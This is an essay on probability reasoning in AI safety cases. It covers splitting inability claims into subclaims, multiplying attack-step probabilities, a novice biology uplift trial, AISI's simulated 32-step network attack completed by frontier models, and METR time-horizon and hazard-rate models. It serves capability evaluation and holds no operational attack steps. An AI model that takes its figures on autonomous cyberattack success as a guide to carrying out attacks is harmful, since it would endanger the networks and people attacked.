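Suppose a developer claims that a small model will give no serious help with cyberattacks in the year after its release. An assessor splits the claim into five subclaims and estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Subclaim | Conditional probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
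| The tests cover every threat that matters | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The test tasks represent the real ones | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Elicitation was adequate | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| The testers measured the scores correctly | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| The result still holds a year after release | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The assessor then merges the middle three subclaims into one, that the model lacks the abilities tested, and gives it 0.85. The calculated confidence is now 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.73. When asked about the whole claim without splitting it, the assessor gives 0.85, a third answer from the same evidence.

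The easiest error to find is in the last subclaim. Half of the assessor's 10% doubt about the year after release came from the chance that users would discover tricks the testers had missed. But by that point in the chain, the assessor should assume that the testers missed nothing important. The 0.85 for elicitation already includes that half of the doubt, so the last figure should be 0.95. This raises the five-part result to 0.67 and the three-part result to 0.77.

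The figures for the middle of the argument are still inconsistent, because the three separate ones multiply to 0.74 while the merged one is 0.85. The merged figure is the same as the one for elicitation alone, so the assessor may have considered only elicitation and forgotten the other two doubts.

The merged subclaim is about the model, while the three separate ones are about the tests. A model can lack an ability even if someone tested it badly, so the assessor has to estimate how likely the model is to lack the ability in each case where one of the three subclaims fails.

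| First subclaim to fail | Probability, if the threats are covered | Chance that the model lacks the ability anyway | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.742 | 1 | 0.742 |
| Representative tasks | 0.100 | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| Adequate elicitation | 0.135 | 0.5 | 0.068 |
| Correct scores | 0.023 | 0.5 | 0.011 |

The contributions add up to 0.86, so the merged figure of 0.85 was about right. The argument can most easily do without the subclaim that elicitation was adequate, because the conclusion is still true in the most cases when that subclaim fails.

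The assessor needs to justify the 0.5 in that row. It is reasonable if the model fell far short of the pass mark, since somewhat better elicitation would still not have let it pass. If the model only just failed, better elicitation would probably have let it pass, and the assessor should use a figure close to zero. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative capability thresholds partly because a low pass mark makes the conclusion depend less on whether the testers found the best possible prompts.

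The unsplit 0.85 has a different fault. The merged subclaim has the same figure, but the whole claim also requires that the tests missed no important threat and that nothing changes after release. Using 0.85 for both treats those two conditions as certain. The assessor was probably thinking only of the tests. Allowing 5% for changes after release and 2.5% for missed threats (a 5% chance of missing one, and a 50% chance that the model can help with it) lowers confidence in the whole claim to 0.79.

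| Version | First answer | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Five subclaims | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Three subclaims | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Unsplit | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The corrected results for five and three subclaims include a 2.5% chance that the tests missed a threat but the model could not help with it. In a real assessment, the estimates would not agree this closely, and the direction of the correction depends on the facts. Here the split estimate changed by 17 percentage points and the unsplit estimate by 6. If the model had scored just below the pass mark, and the assessor could not justify any figure above zero for the failed cases, the five-part estimate would stay at 0.67 and the unsplit estimate would have to fall by 18 points.

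### Ways of reconciling the whole with the parts

The assessor would have found none of these errors with only one figure. The easiest remedy is therefore to ask for confidence in both the whole argument and its parts, provided that the two are judged separately. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers apparently calculated their totals from their premises, so they had no separate total to compare. An assessor should write down a figure for the whole before judging the parts, or a different person should judge the whole. A difference between that figure and the total calculated from the parts is a good reason to recheck the argument's logic.

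The assessor can also adjust all the estimates until they are coherent, without looking for the cause of the gap. The simplest way is to change each of the six original estimates (the five subclaims and the whole) by the same proportion. In the example, each subclaim would rise by 5% and the whole would fall by 5%, but the probability that the scores are correct would then be 1.02, which is impossible. Scaling the doubts (one minus each probability) works better. If the assessor cuts the doubt in every subclaim by 38% and raises the doubt in the whole claim from 15% to 24%, the product of the subclaims and the estimate for the whole are both 0.76.

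The compromise is coherent, and it may be the best answer when nobody can say what went wrong. But it attributes the whole gap to errors in the six figures, when part of the gap came from cases the chain left out, in which the model lacks the ability even though the tests were poor. Changing the six figures cannot account for those cases. The compromise also changes good estimates along with bad ones. In the example, it raises the elicitation figure from 0.85 to 0.91, though nothing suggested that 0.85 was too low.

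A Bayesian belief network can include the missing cases, because it stores a probability for each outcome both when a condition holds and when it fails. The table of failed subclaims above is a small network of this kind, worked out by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby used their software-testing network to calculate how often a faulty program would pass its tests, and got 33%. They traced part of the weakness to the test oracle, and the figure fell to 13% when they required a specification that was easy to test.

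The matching question for an inability argument is how often a dangerous model would score low. Suppose an assessor thinks, before testing, that the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability, and that a model without it scores low 98% of the time. A low score then supports 75% confidence that the ability is missing if a dangerous model scores low 33% of the time, and 88% confidence if it does so 13% of the time. An assessor who works through a chain of subclaims about good testing never estimates this rate directly.

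Networks take more work, though, and somebody has to design them. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no automatic way to derive one from a safety case. Engineers do not seem keen on numerical methods in general. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of these methods and one had a positive opinion. The practitioner with the positive opinion had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

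An assessor can also avoid some errors by splitting a claim only where separate evidence exists. Goemans and colleagues divide claims until evidence can support each one directly, and stop there. In the example, the middle three subclaims pass this test if the developer has gathered evidence for each. Reviewers can regrade a sample of transcripts to check the scores, a second team can try to elicit better performance from the model, and experiments with people can show whether the exercises predict real skill. A developer with only the original test results has no separate evidence for the three subclaims, and would do better to judge them together, with a written list of what could go wrong.

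Separate documents do not always provide separate evidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that the monitoring, revision and shutdown teams in their fragment might share a budget, staff and research. If one underfunded team does all three jobs, the three probabilities mostly reflect the same doubt about that team, and an assessor could put that doubt first as its own subclaim.

Reporting a range is the most honest option when some of the figures are guesses. If nobody knows whether the five original figures are conditional or marginal, the bounds that Bloomfield and Rushby use apply. If the figures are treated as marginal probabilities, the chance that all five subclaims are true is between 0.57 (one minus the sum of the doubts) and 0.85 (the smallest of the five figures). The chance can be as high as 0.85 only if the other four subclaims never fail unless elicitation fails too.

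Varying only the figures that the assessor cannot defend gives a narrower range. After the correction to the last subclaim, confidence is 0.67 if any flaw in the tests means that the claim is false, and 0.80 with the chances that the assessor wrote down. If the developer needs 0.90, every version falls short and there is no point in reconciling them further. If it needs 0.75, the answer depends on elicitation, and a second team should test the model again. If that team fails to improve the score and the assessor therefore raises the figure for elicitation from 0.85 to 0.97, the range becomes 0.76 to 0.85, all of which meets the requirement.

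## Step results and whole-task results in tests of AI models

An inability argument lists what must be true for a model to be safe. An assessor can also list the steps an attacker must complete to cause harm. The attack needs every step to succeed, so the assessor multiplies the attacker's chances of completing each one. A longer list of steps therefore raises the calculated confidence that the model is safe, whereas a longer list of subclaims in an inability argument lowers it.

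### When the attacker needs every step

Suppose the evidence supports a 33% chance that a novice with a model's help could complete a certain attack. If the attack has five equally hard steps, each has a conditional probability of 0.80. An assessor who favors middling numbers writes 0.50 for each step and gets 3% for the whole attack. If the assessor had divided the same attack into three equally hard steps, the right figure for each would have been 0.69, and writing 0.50 would have given 12.5%.

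These results imply 97% and 87.5% confidence that the novice would fail, but the evidence supports only 67%. The attack fails if any one step fails, so each added step reduces the calculated doubt just as another line of evidence would. Assigning 0.50 is cautious for a subclaim that the developer needs to be true, but it can be reckless for a step that the attacker needs to complete. Each real but minor step that a developer adds to the attacker's path at 0.50 halves the calculated risk.

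Most harms can happen by more than one route. With ten independent routes, each made up of five steps that each have a 0.50 chance of success, the chance that at least one route works is 27%. A long list of routes causes an error in the opposite direction from a long list of steps, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel.

The number of steps also affects the comparison between attackers with and without a model. If the model raises the chance of success at every step from 0.50 to 0.60, a three-step attack becomes 1.7 times as likely to succeed and a five-step attack 2.5 times as likely. An assessor who adds steps while assuming the same help at each one will therefore report a smaller absolute risk but a larger relative increase from the model.

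### Taking the steps from a catalogue

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to give such a calculation a better basis. It takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics that attackers use. It treats each tactic as either succeeding or failing, which it calls a strong assumption.

A shared catalogue limits an author's freedom to lengthen or shorten the list, but its level of detail may still not suit guessed probabilities. If each of eight tactics has a 70% chance of success, the whole attack has a 6% chance. The risk models avoid part of this problem by setting some tactics to 100%. Reconnaissance and gathering resources arguably cannot fail, because an attacker will always end up with something. Setting two of the eight tactics to 100% raises the attack's chance of success to 12%.

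But a model may greatly improve the quality of what the attacker gathers. If the step's success probability is 100% with or without the model, the calculation leaves out this improvement. The risk models correct for this by raising the success probabilities of later steps that depend on the preparation, which makes those probabilities conditional on its quality. In the example with six remaining steps at 0.70, raising one of them to 0.85 lifts the total from 12% to 14%. An assessor still has to judge how much the better preparation raises these probabilities, and one who forgets to do so will conclude that the model makes no difference.

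The same source separates two questions about AI assistance. For a type of attack that already exists, an assessor can estimate how much AI changes the probabilities. A ratio is helpful here because an error that multiplies the probabilities with and without AI by the same factor cancels out. A ratio is much less helpful for an unskilled attacker who could not have carried out the attack before, because that person's chance of success might rise tenfold from one in a million and still be negligible. In that case the assessor needs realistic absolute figures.

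### A biology trial that fell short of its step estimates

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, provide a rare case in which researchers estimated the steps and then measured the whole. They ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 76 of them worked with the internet alone and 77 also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The main question was how many would complete three tasks that stand in for part of the work of producing a virus: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. (The materials were harmless.)

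To decide how many participants they needed, the researchers estimated each task separately.

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture, planning estimate | 53% | 58% |
| Molecular cloning, planning estimate | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Virus production, planning estimate | 42% | 63% |
| Product of the three | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| Planning estimate for all three, with correlation | 18.8% | 40.4% |
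| Measured result for all three | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planning estimates for the whole task are higher than the products of the step estimates because Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production. Even the products were too high, by a factor of two for the internet group and six for the group with models.

Most of the error was in the later steps. In the internet group, 42 people succeeded at cell culture, close to the planned share, and 5 of them (12%) completed all three tasks, while the planning figures implied 35%. In the other group, 53 people succeeded at cell culture and 4 of them (8%) completed all three tasks, compared with an implied 70%. The estimates for cloning and virus production were far too high, so multiplication did not cause the error, and a more careful treatment of dependence would not have fixed it.

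In a survey, specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. These forecasts were also too high, but by less than the planning estimates. The difference is weak evidence about splitting because the forecasts and the planning estimates came from different people with different information.

The measured result is also weak evidence that models give no help. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the ratio between the groups, 0.79, has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers recruited about 75 people per group based on their planning estimates, which was far too few for success rates this low. At those rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

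The steps provide more data. Hong and colleagues divided four of the laboratory tasks into 22 smaller stages, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

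The researchers estimate that models make completing the three-task sequence 1.32 times as likely, compared with 1.42 times for a typical task. Cubing 1.42 would overstate the effect, giving 2.9. The estimate for the sequence may be lower partly because it includes cloning, the only task in which the group with models did no better at the end. Models often supplied incorrect sequences and reagents for cloning, so help with earlier steps did not carry through to the end.

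For an inability argument, step results give better warning that models can help, while whole-task results better show whether the help was enough. Neither is conclusive for current models. Hong and colleagues add that the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and may understate what more skilled users could get from the models.

### Finishing a 32-step network attack

Tests of cyber capabilities allow a more direct comparison, because a tester can run the same model through a whole attack many times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry it out. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts,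 the first model to do so. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

An assessor who assigned each of 32 independent steps a 0.90 chance of success, and considered that high, would have predicted a finish rate of 3%. At that rate, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen in about one of every 250 sets of ten. A finish rate of 30% requires an average of about 0.963 per step, and 60% requires 0.984. An assessor who never assigns a step more than 0.95 cannot predict a finish rate above 19%, however strong the model.

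Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the finish rate. For 3 finishes out of 10, a 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%, which corresponds to step probabilities from 0.933 to 0.984. That range is only about five percentage points wide, so an assessor who could judge each step only that precisely would learn no more than the ten attempts had already shown. The improvement from 3 to 6 finishes could be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a separate simulated network that the earlier version had never finished, which makes a real improvement more likely.

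The average number of steps completed helps check whether the steps are equally hard. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April. If every step had the same chance of success and an attempt ended at the first failure, that average would imply a chance of about 0.976 per step and a finish rate of 46%, but AISI measured 30%. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps, which would imply a finish rate of 22%, but none of its ten attempts succeeded. Both differences could be due to chance, but they are also consistent with later steps being harder. If later steps are harder, a finish rate calculated this way from the average number of steps will be too high.

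A model can also retry a step after failing it, so its chance of passing depends partly on how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) the attacker is willing to pay for. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. AISI's separate tests of single skills usually have a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. An assessor who used the capped result for the sixth task in a risk model would have badly underestimated the chance of passing that step.

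High scores on single tasks can instead overstate how well a model would carry out a whole attack. Mythos Preview solved all six of those long tasks, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. But even its newer version failed 4 of 10 attempts at the 20-hour attack, and GPT-5.5 failed 7. A long attack requires keeping track of earlier results and choosing what to do next, which tests of single skills mostly leave out.

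In a whole-task test, one hard step can hide how well a model would do on the later steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed at the other simulated network, which represents industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A person who could get past that part might have gained useful help with the rest. Anyone who argues inability from a failed whole attack should report where the model stopped, and testers should try the model on the later steps separately.

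These results come from networks without active defenders, where the attacker already has access and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. A real attack needs more than the 32 steps. An assessor could reasonably multiply the finish rate by estimates for the missing steps, provided each estimate is for the same attacker using the same model.

### A failure rate that does not depend on the cuts

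In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a way to combine steps that gives the same answer however many steps a task is divided into. He used METR's tests, which measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five.

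Ord's model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, like an atom that has the same chance of decaying in every second. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

With h at 60 minutes, a 60-minute task has a probability of 0.50. Splitting it into six 10-minute pieces gives each piece 0.891, and 0.891⁶ is again 0.50. One 20-minute piece and forty 1-minute pieces also give 0.50, because the exponents add up to the same total time. The formula raises the step probabilities automatically as the steps get shorter. The doubt in a short piece is roughly proportional to its length, and under that condition splitting the task doesn't lower the calculated confidence.

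The model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. Ord found that this prediction was within the margin of error for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's late 2025 figures for both horizons.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Success at the 50% horizon, predicted from the measured 80% horizon |
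|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |

The last column matters most for a risk assessment. Opus 4.5 completes 80% of 27-minute tasks. If each 27-minute stretch of a nearly five-hour task independently had that chance of success, the model would complete the whole task 9% of the time. On METR's curve, it succeeds 50% of the time. In this case, multiplying short-task results underestimates the model's success rate by a factor of more than five.

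The size of the gap is uncertain. A METR (2026) note on the limits of its time horizons gives a 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR fits one curve with two parameters to all the results, so the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement and can change with performance on hard tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the 50% horizon rose by 11%, which is small compared with that interval. Even at the lower end of the interval, Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

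The rule also depends on what counts as one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task. An attack may contain some steps that the attacker can check and repeat separately and others that build on everything before them. Adding up the minutes makes sense only for the second kind of step.

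### Falling failure rates

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted the same data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution:

P(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k sets how the failure rate changes. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, a k below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on, and a k above 1 means it rises. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. The strongest models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while people doing the same tasks had about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord called the finding that k was below 1 convincing because it held for every model.

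When k is below 1, the number of pieces matters again. An agent with k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes has a 0.84 probability of completing a separate 29-minute task. If a task as long as the horizon is cut into ten equal pieces and each is given that probability, the product is 0.17 instead of 0.50. The chain rule gives the correct 0.50 only if later pieces get higher probabilities, because an agent that has got through the first half-hour is more likely to get through the next.

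This formula's prediction for Opus 4.5 is closer to the measurement but still too high. With k = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon is 44 minutes, and matching the measured 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, which would have explained its unusual pair of horizons. He was puzzled that the fitted value was similar to that of other models, and suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

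Hamilton also found that METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull, but according to Ord, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. Anyone who needs step probabilities of 0.99 for a long chain will therefore have trouble getting them from current tests.

### Hard tasks or hard minutes

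A falling failure rate in METR's data may not mean that agents become more reliable as they work. Some tasks may simply be easier than others of the same length. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks, and on the other half has a constant failure rate with a 50% horizon of 37 minutes. Its overall success is then 80% on 27-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, as for Opus 4.5, although the failure rate never changes within any task. (The example is too crude for longer tasks, since overall success would never drop below half.)

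METR reports that, on tasks near its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length are central to that analysis.

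*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the kind of curve METR fits cannot distinguish the two explanations, however much data is used. Any such curve with a falling failure rate could come from tasks that each have a constant or rising rate. Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish the explanations, under some assumptions. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the chance that two attempts at a 30-minute task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a 60-minute task succeeds. If the rate falls during a task, the matching single task is longer than 60 minutes, and if it rises, the matching single task is shorter.

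Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual attempts and found no model for which the evidence clearly pointed to a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, it pointed to a rising rate, as would happen if early mistakes caused later ones. The newer data also pointed to a rising rate for most of the strongest models, but not for any of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, which cannot be confirmed from METR's data because nobody tested the same task at several lengths.

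If most of the variation lies between tasks, an average success rate is a poor estimate of the model's chance of completing a particular step. The average doesn't show whether an attack consists of steps the model always completes, in which case it will nearly always succeed, or includes a step the model never completes, in which case it will always fail unless the attacker finds another way past that step. Repeating each step several times would show this, and would also improve estimates of what a persistent attacker can do. Five independent attempts at 50% each would give a 97% chance of at least one success. If the model always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, the average is still 50%, but the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 66%.
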